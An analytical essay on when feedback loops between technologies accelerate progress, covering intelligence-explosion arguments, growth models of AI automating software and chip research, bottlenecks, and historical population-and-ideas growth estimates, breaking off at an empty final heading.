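# When feedback between technologies accelerates progress and when it stalls

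## What a feedback loop between technologies is, and when it speeds progress up

In a feedback loop between technologies, what a technology produces helps improve that same technology later, directly or through other technologies. Computer chips and artificial intelligence (AI) form such a loop. Faster chips let developers train more capable AI models, and engineers then use those models to help design new chips and to write the software that trains the next model. Forethought's research note *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) divides this into three loops, in which AI writes better AI software, AI designs better chips, and AI and robots build more chips.

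Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that most technologies have feedback effects of some kind. AI has had them for a long time. Because such loops are common, finding one tells us very little about whether progress will speed up, which depends on how strong the loop is.

Growth here means relative growth, the percentage by which something rises in a year, so a rise from 1 to 2 counts the same as a rise from 2 to 4. Acceleration is an increase in that percentage. David Thorstad points out in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that steady doubling counts as acceleration only if one measures absolute gains. Forethought gives a simple numerical example. A system with 200 units of input makes 20 units of output and puts 2 of them back, so its inputs grow by 1%. Later the inputs reach 400. If output has also doubled, to 40,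 then 4 units go back and the feedback loop keeps growth at 1%. If output has quadrupled to 80, then 8 units go back and the same loop raises growth to 2%.

Acceleration can also come from outside the loop, such as when a company hires more researchers or buys more chips. Cunningham and colleagues use the term self-sustaining acceleration only for acceleration that continues without growth in outside inputs. In a model, explosive growth is growth that reaches infinity in finite time. Thorstad cites a model by Nick Bostrom in which machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level at 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Nothing in the world does this, so outside the models explosive growth means a period of rising growth rates that some limit ends.

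### Good's argument, and the gap in it

The best-known claim about such a loop comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that once people put a good enough machine to work designing a better one, an "explosion" would "clearly" occur. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

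Good's conclusion doesn't follow from his premises, which imply that each machine can produce a better one but leave open how much better, and how soon. The philosopher David Chalmers, who defends a version of the argument, supplied the missing premise in *The Singularity* (2010). He called it the proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He also described how it could fail. Suppose one generation of machines gains 10% in intelligence, the next 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good requires, but the total gain never exceeds about 21%, however many generations follow.

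Even proportionate gains are not enough for acceleration. If every generation is 10% better than the last and takes just as long to build, intelligence grows exponentially at a constant rate. For that rate to rise, the steps must get bigger or the time between them must shrink. Chalmers describes a case in which the time shrinks, the "speed explosion", which he traces to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Suppose chip speed doubles with every two years of designers' work, and the designers are themselves programs running on those chips. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and infinitely many fit into four years. This requires each doubling to take the same amount of work as the one before, which is the assumption most open to doubt.

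Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, restated the problem as one about reinvestment, asking how much further an AI improves by putting its gains back into itself. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) uses the example of the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. While each neutron led on average to less than one new neutron, the reaction levelled off. At a ratio of 1.0006, it doubled every two minutes. A small change in the strength of a loop can therefore alter the outcome. The reactor's threshold separates levelling off from steady doubling, but progress accelerates, in the sense used here, only when each doubling takes less time than the last.

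### One technology, one formula

Economists locate that second boundary with a model that Charles I. Jones published in 1995 and that Cunningham and colleagues apply to AI. Let S be the level of a technology, say the amount of useful work that a fixed set of chips can do with the current AI software, and let E be research effort. Then, apart from a constant that depends on the units:

rate of improvement of S = E^λ × S^(1−β)

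The left-hand side is the absolute gain per year. Dividing by S gives the growth rate, E^λ × S^(−β), which makes the two exponents easier to interpret.

The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice the progress. If it is 0.5, they make only about 1.4 times as much, because some of them work on the same ideas. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. When λ and β are both 1, a technology that has doubled needs twice the research effort to keep growing at the same percentage rate. With λ still at 1, it needs about 1.4 times the effort if β is 0.5, and no more than before if β is zero.

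Economists call such exponents elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. Here the elasticity of the rate of improvement is λ with respect to research effort and 1−β with respect to the existing level of the technology.

Dividing λ by β gives the returns to research, r, which is the number of times the technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. For λ below 1, this interpretation holds when effort grows at a steady rate. Researchers estimate r from growth rates. If effort has grown by 10% a year for a long time and the technology by 12%, r is about 1.2.

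So far, the technology does not contribute to its own research. With a fixed number of human researchers, growth fades if β is above zero. A β above zero seems to be normal in industry. Cunningham and colleagues report that stable growth in fields from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research effort.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, use a deliberately crude example to show what happens when the technology itself does the research. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of AI software, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the second doubling takes only three papers, the two AI researchers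 finish them in a month and a half, and progress speeds up even though ideas are still getting harder to find. The dividing line between speeding up and slowing down is where each doubling needs exactly twice as many papers as the last.

The formula puts the line in the same place. Let effort grow in proportion to S, with λ equal to 1. The growth rate is then proportional to S^(1−β), which rises as S rises whenever β is below 1, that is, whenever r is above 1. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. With r = 1.2 that factor is about 0.89, and because the times shrink by a constant factor, infinitely many doublings fit into about nine times the length of the first. With r = 1 all doublings take equal time. With r = 0.8 each takes about 1.19 times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes a year, the three cases run like this:

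| r | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for all ten (a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 10.7 months | 7.6 months | 4.2 months | 6.3 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 14.3 months | 24 months | 57 months | 24.6 years |

When r is close to 1, the early doublings look much alike, and noisy data could easily hide the difference between 10.7 and 14.3 months. Progress can continue even when r is below 1. Eth and Davidson calculate that if r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month, AI software would still improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year.

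An r of exactly 1 is a knife-edge case, and there is no particular reason to expect it of a technology that people leave alone. But Eth and Davidson suggest that governments could unintentionally hold AI near that value by putting up barriers when progress seems too fast and removing them when it seems too slow, much as they did with COVID lockdowns.

The threshold for r depends on the assumption that research effort grows as fast as S. If people still do part of the work, so that a 1% improvement in the technology adds only 0.5% to research effort, r has to exceed 2 before growth speeds up. For AI software on a fixed stock of chips, Eth and Davidson guess that r is between 0.5 and 2, so even their upper figure would only equal that threshold. When several fields speed one another up, the condition changes again because it has to account for all the links at once.

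### What weakens a loop

A loop that is strong enough today may not stay that way. The formula treats elasticities as constant for convenience, but Cunningham and colleagues expect them to change. Diminishing returns, bottlenecks and ceilings can lower them.

The formula already accounts for diminishing returns through β. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked: the easy fish go first, and the rest are harder to catch. He adds that the difficulty comes from the pond rather than the angler, so replacing human researchers with AI does not remove it. That seems right, but growth can still accelerate. In the r = 1.2 case above, where β is 0.83, ideas get harder to find at every step, but the supply of researchers grows fast enough to more than compensate. Thorstad's point matters more for how long the acceleration can last. Anyone who expects a thousandfold improvement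 has to believe that β stays low throughout, and data from a few doublings cannot show that.

A bottleneck is an input that others cannot replace, so its slow growth limits the whole process. A factory with a million left shoes and ten right shoes can sell only ten pairs, and a better machine for making left shoes will not change that. In AI research, the bottleneck might be computing power for experiments. Ten times as many AI researchers sharing the same chips cannot run ten times as many trials of the same size. Thorstad notes that if engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the remaining tenth, the whole process gets at most ten times faster.

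Bottlenecks can also end an acceleration. Suppose an AI training process has two necessary steps that cost the same, and AI helps to improve only one of them. Making that step a hundred times cheaper cuts the total cost roughly in half. After that, even a further millionfold improvement in the same step saves only about 1% of what is left. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", in which the condition for self-sustaining acceleration holds for a while, until the unimproved step makes up most of the cost. They list human labour, data and several kinds of computing power as possible bottlenecks in AI. Unlike diminishing returns, a bottleneck has an obvious remedy, which is to get more of whatever is scarce, though that may take years and a great deal of money.

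A ceiling is a level that no amount of research can pass. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel, a low-level routine that carries out calculations on a chip. A kernel that already runs at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as efficient. Physics presumably sets a ceiling for every technology, so Forethought treats any acceleration as one part of an S-shaped curve, in which growth speeds up, then slows, then stops.

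The distance to the ceiling is often unknown. Eth and Davidson accept that r must fall to zero at the physical limit for a given amount of hardware, but they see no good reason for that limit to be just above the first AI systems able to do all AI research. Thorstad would put the burden of proof on anyone who predicts growth through many orders of magnitude. Both positions are reasonable, and they are compatible. Not knowing of a nearby ceiling is a poor reason to count on a distant one, and the formula can't be used to estimate the distance because it doesn't include a ceiling.

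We know from theory which quantities matter, but we have to find their values in the record of actual technologies. For any particular loop, we need to know which advances contributed to which others, whether the growth rate itself rose or the technology merely kept growing while people put in more effort, and what ended the rise or kept it from starting.

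## The condition for acceleration when several fields feed one another

Several technologies can accelerate together even when none of them would accelerate alone. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) derived the condition for this with any number of fields and estimated it for AI. Their model keeps the formula for a single technology but lets progress in each field depend on how advanced the others are. A spillover is the strength of that dependence.

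### Two fields

Let A₁ be the level of chip technology and A₂ the level of AI software, and hold the number of human researchers fixed in both fields. Apart from constants that depend on the units, the growth rates are:

growth rate of A₁ = A₁^(−β₁) × A₂^(φ₁₂)

growth rate of A₂ = A₂^(−β₂) × A₁^(φ₂₁)

The betas measure how quickly ideas get harder to find, as before. The spillover φ₁₂ (phi) is the percentage by which chip progress speeds up when AI software gets 1% better, and φ₂₁ is the same thing in the other direction. If a spillover is 0.4, doubling one technology makes the other improve about 1.3 times as fast. Growth explodes when the product of the spillovers exceeds the product of the betas:

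φ₁₂ × φ₂₁ > β₁ × β₂

Suppose β is 0.5 for chips and 0.4 for software, which gives a product of 0.20. Either field would slow down on its own. If both spillovers are 0.4, their product is 0.16, which is below 0.20, and the two fields slow down together. If both are 0.5, their product is 0.25, which is above 0.20, and growth explodes.

The products determine whether an improvement grows or shrinks as its effects pass from one field to the other and back. With spillovers of 0.4 in each direction, a 1% improvement in chips speeds up software progress by 0.4%. Software can then get 1% better before its own diminishing returns cancel that boost. The better software speeds up chip progress by 0.4%, but diminishing returns are stronger in chips, so they cancel the boost after a further improvement of 0.8%. That 0.8% leads to another 0.64% in the next round, and so on. With spillovers of 0.5, the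 original 1% leads to a further 1.25%, and each round adds more than the one before.

A one-way benefit adds nothing to the feedback between two fields. Better chips make weather forecasts more accurate, but if better forecasts don't improve chips, the spillover from forecasting to chips is zero. The product of the two spillovers is then also zero, however much the forecasts improve.

### More than two fields

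Three fields can accelerate together even when no two of them could alone, so checking each pair is not enough. Suppose each field has a β of 0.5 and a spillover of 0.3 to each of the other two. Any two alone fall well short of the condition, because the product of their spillovers (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09) is less than the product of their βs (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25). But if all three get 1% better, each gains 0.6% in speed from the other two and loses 0.5% to its own diminishing returns, so growth rises in all three.

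The general rule therefore puts every link into one table, the feedback matrix M. In the notation of Cunningham and colleagues, the entry in row i and column j is the percentage by which the yearly gain in field i rises when the level of field j rises by 1%. The spillovers fill the places off the diagonal, and the effect of each field on itself, 1−β, goes on the diagonal. Growth explodes when

ρ(M) > 1

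where ρ(M) is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales up a set of numbers whose proportions it leaves unchanged. For the chips and software above, the largest eigenvalue is about 0.95 when the spillovers are 0.4 and 1.05 when they are 0.5.

The rule is met when some mix of improvements across the fields would raise every field's growth rate at once. With spillovers of 0.5, a gain of 1% in chips and 1.1% in software is such a mix. With spillovers of 0.4, no mix works, because a software gain large enough to raise the growth rate of chips is too large for software's own growth rate to rise, and vice versa.

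### Money and automation

So far, each field benefits only from the knowledge in the others. Research also costs money, and better technology provides more of it by raising output. People invest part of the extra output in machines and equipment, some of which are used in research.

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) studied a simple form of this economic loop in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. In one of their examples, machines do half the tasks in both goods production and research, and β is 0.5. Suppose ideas improve by 1% and this directly raises output by 1%. Some of the output becomes new machines, which produce more output and so more machines, until the stock of machines has grown by 2%. This adds 1% to research effort, which, with a β of 0.5, supports a further 2% improvement in ideas. Because this improvement is larger than the initial 1%, growth explodes even though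 people still do half the tasks. It would explode as long as a 1% gain in ideas directly added more than 0.5% to output.

The condition was right, but its published proof contained an error, which the economist Philip Trammell found and repaired. *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (Jones 2026) includes a second, shorter proof by the AI model ChatGPT 5.2 Pro.

Davidson and colleagues combine the economic loop with separate loops through software and chips. Automation connects these loops. When people do all the research, better AI software does not add to research effort. Once AI does some of the tasks, the effort in a field grows with the supply of AI labour (the total amount of work that AI systems can do). Better software, better chips and more chips all increase that supply.

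Let f be the share of tasks that AI does in each of four activities: software research, hardware research, general research (the rest of research and development) and the production of goods and services. With the values that Davidson and colleagues chose for AI, growth explodes if

f(software) + 5 × f(hardware) + 0.53 × f(general) + f(output) > 1

Each term is the further percentage rise in AI labour that a 1% rise produces through one route. If AI does a fifth of hardware research, 1% more AI labour adds 0.2% to research effort on chips. The returns to research, r, are 5 for hardware, so chips end up 1% better, and this alone raises AI labour by another 1%. For software r is 1, and for general research it is 0.53. General research raises output, and output pays for more chips. The last term is the extra output that AI labour produces directly.

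The hardware figure matches estimates by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found unusually high returns in semiconductor research. The thresholds follow by setting the shares equal wherever AI does any of the work:

| Where AI does a share f of the tasks | Condition | Share needed |
|---|---|---|
| All four activities | 7.53 × f > 1 | 13% |
| Software and hardware research only | 6 × f > 1 | 17% |
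| Hardware research only | 5 × f > 1 | 20% |
| Software research only | f > 1 | never quite met |

The last row is relevant because much of the debate concerns AI that improves its own software. If r is exactly 1, automating all software research reaches the threshold but does not pass it. Also automating just 5% of the tasks in the other three activities raises the sum to about 1.33, which is above the threshold.

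In simulations by Davidson and colleagues, that combination makes growth infinite within six years. Growth becomes infinite in 16 years if 15% of tasks are automated across the board, and in nine if 20% are. These last two times come from a figure caption, and the body text swaps them. The caption is presumably correct, since it would be odd for more automation to delay the explosion.

A larger sum doesn't always bring an earlier date. Automating 20% of everything gives a sum of 1.51, higher than the 1.33 for full automation of software research, but takes three years longer. The condition measures whether growth speeds up, while the date also depends on how fast each technology is improving at the start. The difference is probably because AI software is already improving quickly.

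### How far to trust the numbers

Davidson and colleagues estimated software returns from chess engines and computer vision because these fields have long records of progress, but neither is much like research on today's general-purpose models. The effect of an error in this estimate depends on the scenario. If the true r for software were 0.5, the threshold for automation across the board would rise only from 13% to 14%, because two-thirds of the loop's strength comes from hardware. But full automation of software research with 5% elsewhere would no longer be enough, since the sum would fall to 0.83. If hardware returns were half as high instead, the threshold across the board would rise to 20%.

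The simulations also assume very high investment rates. The investment rate does not appear in the condition, so a lower rate would delay the dates without changing the thresholds. The simulations also treat automation as a single shock, after which the shares stay fixed. In practice, automation would come gradually, which would delay the start, but it would probably also continue, which would strengthen the loop later. I put much more weight on the finding that small shares in several fields can add up than on any of the three dates.

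Cunningham and colleagues calibrate the condition to present-day AI instead of using assumed shares. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score. For progress to accelerate, the strengths of three links must multiply to more than 1: from research effort to better algorithms, from better algorithms to capability, and from capability back to research effort. They put the first at 1 and the second at about 6.5, so the third must be more than about 1/6.5, which means each extra ECI point has to raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

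For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues took Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025. Anthropic's engineers had estimated that AI made them four times as productive. If AI contributed nothing at the start of that period, a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is probably too high, so the true figure may be lower still. They also think the gain per point is rising, and an average over 16 points is a poor guide to the most recent one. Their calculation leaves out the economic loop and any improvement in chips, on which Davidson and colleagues' result mostly depends.

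Aghion and colleagues distinguish two kinds of explosion. In one, growth rates rise without limit but are finite at every date. In the other, output becomes infinite by a particular date, as in the simulations above. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, an essay published by Forethought, argues that the second kind is harder to reach than recent economic models suggest, because the time it takes to go around the loop would have to fall rapidly towards zero. If every trip requires a new generation of chips, and each generation takes at least a year, growth can keep rising from year to year but will always be finite. A limit on how much research can usefully run in parallel would have a similar effect.

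That objection leaves the threshold standing and changes only what happens well above it.

### When human work becomes the bottleneck

The thresholds in the table generously assume that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human labour, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 1. At that value, a given percentage increase in AI labour has the same percentage effect on research however scarce people become. Below 1, the scarcer input becomes a bottleneck.

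Davidson and colleagues give an example with an elasticity of 0.5 and half the tasks automated. When there is as much AI labour as human labour, AI's weight in effective labour is 0.5, so 1% more AI labour adds 0.5% to the work done. The weight falls to 0.09 when there is ten times as much AI labour as human labour, and to 0.01 when there is a hundred times as much. Doubling AI labour again then adds almost nothing, because the half of the tasks that people still do limits the total.

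If these weights replace the automated shares in the calibrated condition, an explosion would end once AI labour sufficiently outgrew human labour. With half the tasks automated in all four activities and equal amounts of AI and human labour, the sum is about 3.8, far above the threshold. It drops below the threshold when AI labour reaches about six and a half times human labour, which is less than three doublings from the start. When AI labour is ten times human labour, the sum is 0.7.

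The remedy is to keep automating. The model of Aghion and colleagues gives the speed required. To keep AI's weight constant, the ratio of automated to unautomated tasks has to grow at (1−σ) times the growth rate of AI labour per unit of human labour, where σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution. At 0.5, a hundredfold rise in AI labour calls for a tenfold rise in that ratio:

| AI labour per unit of human labour | AI's weight if it stays at half the tasks | Share of tasks AI must do to keep the weight at 0.5 |
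|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.09 | 76% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 97% |

If AI labour doubles every year, the share of tasks left to people has to shrink by about 29% a year once that share is small. Davidson and colleagues conclude that their result holds despite bottlenecks if automation is fast enough. This is correct, but much of the argument then depends on the speed of automation, which they take as given in their condition, rather than on the strength of the loop.

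Aghion and colleagues model how the pace of automation affects research when the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1. A single burst of automation makes the level of ideas jump, but growth then returns to its old long-run rate if ideas are getting harder to find. Automating a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year raises the growth rate permanently, but the rate does not keep rising. At an elasticity of 0.5, automating 2% of the remaining tasks each year adds about 4% a year to effective research, because the same researchers concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. The bottleneck disappears only when machines can do every task. In their model, growth then explodes if existing ideas make new ones easier to find.

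The second of these results helps explain why growth in rich countries was fairly steady for most of the twentieth century, even though machines have been taking over tasks for two centuries. When automation keeps renewing a feedback loop at a constant pace, the loop can sustain growth without accelerating it.

Even complete automation might not be enough, because some necessary inputs are hard to improve for physical reasons. Aghion and colleagues contrast computers, which have become about a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War, with power plants, whose efficiency is limited by thermodynamics. They offer computing as a cautionary example because economic growth did not accelerate despite the gain in speed.

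They also describe how incentives can become a bottleneck. Suppose each innovation has a first step that machines do and a second that needs human researchers. If machines speed up the first step, each new product displaces the last one sooner, so companies earn less from funding the second. In the extreme case, where there is no time between innovations, the return on human research falls to zero and growth tapers off. This result depends on private companies funding the research and on the second step still needing people.

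### Weak links since 1950

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) try to measure from data how quickly machines took over tasks in the United States in the past. They call tasks that limit everything else "weak links". They assume an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, which makes bottlenecks tighter than in the example above.

No statistical agency counts automated tasks, so the estimates here come from an AI tool, ChatGPT's Deep Research. For each sector, it listed essential tasks that people could in principle do and estimated how far machines had taken over each one at different dates. By this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Each year, they took over an average of 1.7% of the tasks people still did.

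Jones and Tonetti calculate that, with an elasticity of 0.3, automation at that pace would raise the productivity of labour by about 2.4% a year, because workers have fewer tasks to cover. The measured increase was 2.3%, which leaves roughly nothing for people getting better at given tasks or for other sources of growth. Yet total factor productivity growth, the part of output growth that additional capital and labour do not account for, was 1.2% a year. Most of it must have come from machines improving at the tasks they already did. They find that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, and that the gap was at least three points in every sector they studied.

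The benefit of automation comes mainly after the switch. When a company replaces a worker with a machine, the two cost about the same, so little changes at first. But the machine then improves every year, while the worker hardly does. Jones and Tonetti calculated that if businesses had kept the 1950 division of tasks between workers and machines, while machines improved as fast as they actually did, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared. For single industries, they froze the division of tasks in 1987 and found losses of 57% in motor vehicles and 20% in computers.

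The direction of the result is more credible than its size, which is sensitive to the assumptions. If the AI tool overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, the minimum advantage of machines over people in private business drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. If the elasticity is 0.1, the 87% falls to 57%.

The assumption behind it, that tasks are hard to substitute for one another, has better support. If computing power could easily replace other inputs, businesses should have spent a growing share of their income on it as it got cheaper. A chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. But the share of private-sector income that goes to computers, which rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, has since fallen to about 3%.

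Under the same assumption, even very large improvements matter surprisingly little if they are confined to one part of the economy. Software accounts for about 2% of American output. Jones and Tonetti calculate that making everything software does infinitely productive would raise output by about 2% at an elasticity of 0.5, and by less at 0.3. Doing the same for the tasks that earn half of all labour income, a stand-in for work that a person could do on a computer, would raise output by less than a fifth at an elasticity of 0.3 but more than triple it at 0.75. Neither calculation includes feedback to research.

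The projections include a feedback loop in which machines gradually take over tasks in production and research, and the resulting ideas improve machines and speed up further automation. If AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950, annual growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy comes to behave like the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite around 2060. Income stays finite if even 3% of tasks always need people.

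Jones and Tonetti measure the loop's strength differently, again with a threshold of 1. Their measure is 0.95 for the private-business case and 2.06 for the computer-industry case. Even at twice the threshold, growth can take about 40 years to explode, because the weak links have to be removed first. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) illustrates weak links with a computer that inverts a matrix at enormous speed while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

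The elasticity partly explains why these results are slower than the explosions in six to 16 years, but the two models also describe research differently. Davidson and colleagues give chips and AI software their own research sectors, with returns of 5 and 1. Jones and Tonetti have one stock of ideas for the entire economy, with a β of 3, which means returns of one-third. They also assume investment stays at 20% of output. Their slow results are therefore weak evidence about whether AI software and chips could accelerate while the rest of the economy lags behind.

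However, their history fits poorly with the low thresholds. Machines already did far more than 13% of tasks in 1950, and growth did not explode. The comparison is imperfect, because a lathe or a tractor is not AI labour and does not improve with better software. Still, it suggests that the number of tasks machines do is a poor guide to growth unless one also knows how important those tasks are.

Past rates of automation also bear on whether automation can outpace bottlenecks. Machines took over roughly 2% of the remaining tasks each year across private business, and a little over 4% in computers and software. If AI labour doubled every year and the elasticity were 0.3, the share of tasks done by humans would have to shrink by nearly 40% a year to keep AI's weight constant, about nine times the fastest pace in the data.

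Past speeds may not apply to AI. In *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post responding to a talk by Jones, Bayesian Investor predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, on the grounds that automation will come earlier than Jones allows for. The post quotes 13% for 2040 from the fastest case in the paper, which is higher than in the March 2026 draft, so the projections seem to have changed. The disagreement is mainly about how soon machines can do the last tasks, which data on tractors and spreadsheets can't settle.

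### How uneven progress ends a spurt

The arithmetic for AI and human labour at an elasticity of 0.5 also applies to the earlier example of a training process with two equally costly steps, only one of which AI improves. Once AI has made that step a hundred times cheaper, the step accounts for 1% of the total cost, so its weight in the loop has fallen from 0.5 to 0.01.

Such a growth spurt ends sooner than one might expect. Suppose the step that AI helps with has a β of 0.5, and each 1% gain in the efficiency of the whole process speeds up research on that step by 3%. These numbers are generous, and overall progress accelerates at first, but it starts to slow once the step reaches about 1.7 times its original efficiency. Research on the step keeps speeding up until the step is five times as efficient as it was originally. Between those two points, the people working on the step would see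 their progress accelerate while progress in the whole process was already slowing.

Narrow measures of AI progress are risky evidence of a general acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with tasks where checking a result takes few resources, such as making an existing model run with less computation. They expect it to help less with designing new model architectures, where a proper test can require an expensive training run. They also consider a case in which AI becomes very good at improving algorithms but not as good at most other work. Algorithmic efficiency could then accelerate without AI's effect on the economy accelerating.

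A spurt that ends this way can start again if AI begins to help with the step that is holding the others back. The second spurt would not need any new discovery about the first step, because the gains already made there would now improve the whole process. If the second step also improved a hundredfold, the whole process would be a hundred times cheaper than at the start.

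## Population and ideas from prehistory to the twentieth century

Population and ideas have reinforced each other for as long as humans have existed. More people have more ideas, better ideas let people get more food from the same land, and more food keeps more people alive. The loop works because ideas are what economists call nonrival, which means that any number of people can use one without using it up. Once someone has invented the plough, every farmer can use the design, although each still needs a separate plough. A larger population therefore gets more use out of each invention, and it also contains more potential inventors.

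The economist Michael Kremer, in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), turned this into a model and compared it with a million years of population estimates. Let A be the level of technology and P the number of people, on a fixed amount of land. The argument takes three steps:

1. Food limits population. Output is A × P^α, with α (alpha) below 1 because each extra worker on the same land adds less. When output per person rises above subsistence, population grows until output per person is back where it was. P therefore ends up proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). If α is two-thirds, technology that is 1% better supports 3% more people.
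2. People produce ideas. If each person is equally likely to invent something however many others there are, the growth rate of A is g × P, where g is research productivity per person.
3. Together, these make the growth rate of P equal to g/(1−α) × P.

Population's percentage growth rate is then proportional to its size, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the modeled population becomes infinite in finite time.

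The acceleration doesn't depend on step 2's assumption that ideas never get harder to find. Because a 1% improvement brings 3% more people, the returns to research, r, only have to exceed one-third here, instead of 1. In Kremer's rough calibration, ideas do get harder to find (β is 0.6), but the implied r is still 2.

Separate evidence supports the first step. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, compared pre-industrial societies and found that better technology led to larger populations but not to significantly richer ones.

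### What the population figures show

Kremer's series runs from 125,000 people a million years ago to 5.3 billion in 1990. These are its average growth rates:

| Period | People at the start | Growth per year | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 BC to 10,000 BC | 1 million | 0.0007% | 95,000 years |
| 10,000 BC to AD 1 | 4 million | 0.037% | 1,900 years |
| AD 1 to 1600 | 170 million | 0.073% | 950 years |
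| 1600 to 1800 | 545 million | 0.25% | 280 years |
| 1800 to 1900 | 900 million | 0.59% | 120 years |
| 1900 to 1960 | 1.6 billion | 1.0% | 67 years |
| 1960 to 1970 | 3.0 billion | 2.0% | 34 years |
| 1980 to 1990 | 4.5 billion | 1.8% | 38 years |

Kremer regressed the population growth rate in each of 37 periods on population at the start of the period. Each additional billion people was associated with population growth about 0.52 percentage points a year faster. The fitted line passed almost exactly through zero, as the model requires, and population accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. That figure overstates the model's fit, because a few large modern values dominate the calculation. When Kremer gave long periods more weight than short ones, the slope hardly changed, but the share of variation explained fell to 62%.

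A correlation over time can't show that larger populations produced more ideas, since technology might have sped up for some other reason and increased the population. Kremer's second test addresses this by comparing regions that were separated for thousands of years. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island from the Old World and from one another. If population drives invention, technology should have advanced faster in the larger territories.

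When Europeans arrived, larger territories had more advanced technology. The Old World was the most advanced. The Americas had cities, farming and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and they had lost the ability to make bone tools. On Flinders Island, the last inhabitants had died out thousands of years earlier. Kremer calculates that the ranking of five territories by technology would match their ranking by size by chance only once in 120 times.

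However, five cases are very few, and the territories differed in more than size. The model also matches the Old World's actual population density in 1500 only if population has an effect about six times as strong as in the regression, and it then predicts only a sixth of the estimated density of the Americas. I think the comparison is decent evidence that isolation and small populations hold back technology, but it gives little support to any particular formula.

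### One curve or several jumps

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), Robin Hanson proposed that the growth rate stayed roughly constant for long stretches and jumped between them. He used estimates of total world output, most of which economists had derived from population figures. Three modes fit the series: hunting, when output doubled every 224,000 years; farming, when it doubled every 909 years; and industry, when it doubled every 6.3 years. This fit had an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for a single accelerating curve that reached infinity in 2004.

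Hanson's model fits more closely partly because it has eight adjustable numbers, while a simple accelerating curve has about three. Hanson's estimates put the world halfway into the industrial mode in 2020, which implies growth of about 5.5% a year by then, but actual growth over the previous two decades averaged less than 4%.

Hanson also estimated that another jump of similar size would produce an economy that doubles every one to two weeks. In the final version, Hanson gives a doubling time of days and describes the evidence as weak, which seems fair with so few past jumps to extrapolate from.

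David Roodman, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, made the most careful attempt to fit a single curve. Roodman (2020), *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, let the growth rate of world output depend on output raised to a power B, and added random shocks, such as a plague or a lucky invention, whose effects carry forward. Growth is exponential if B is zero and accelerates towards infinity if B is above zero.

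Using data from 10,000 BC to 2019, Roodman estimated B at 0.55, which means growth becomes about 1.46 times as fast whenever output doubles. Most of the historical figures fall near the middle of the model's simulated range. In simulations starting from 2019, the median path reaches infinite output in 2047, and other choices of data put that date between 2041 and 2060. When the same model is fitted to population alone, the date is 2175.

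The fit is worst in the last two centuries. Roodman reports in an essay for Open Philanthropy that output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of the simulations that used only earlier data. Since 1990 it has been low relative to the simulations. On a curve of this kind, the growth rate equals 1/(B × the number of years left before output becomes infinite). With 28 years left in 2019, the curve implies growth of about 6.5% a year, but world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is 3.7% a year. On the curve, output reaches $500 trillion by 2037, nearly seven times its 2019 level.

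### The dispute over the early figures

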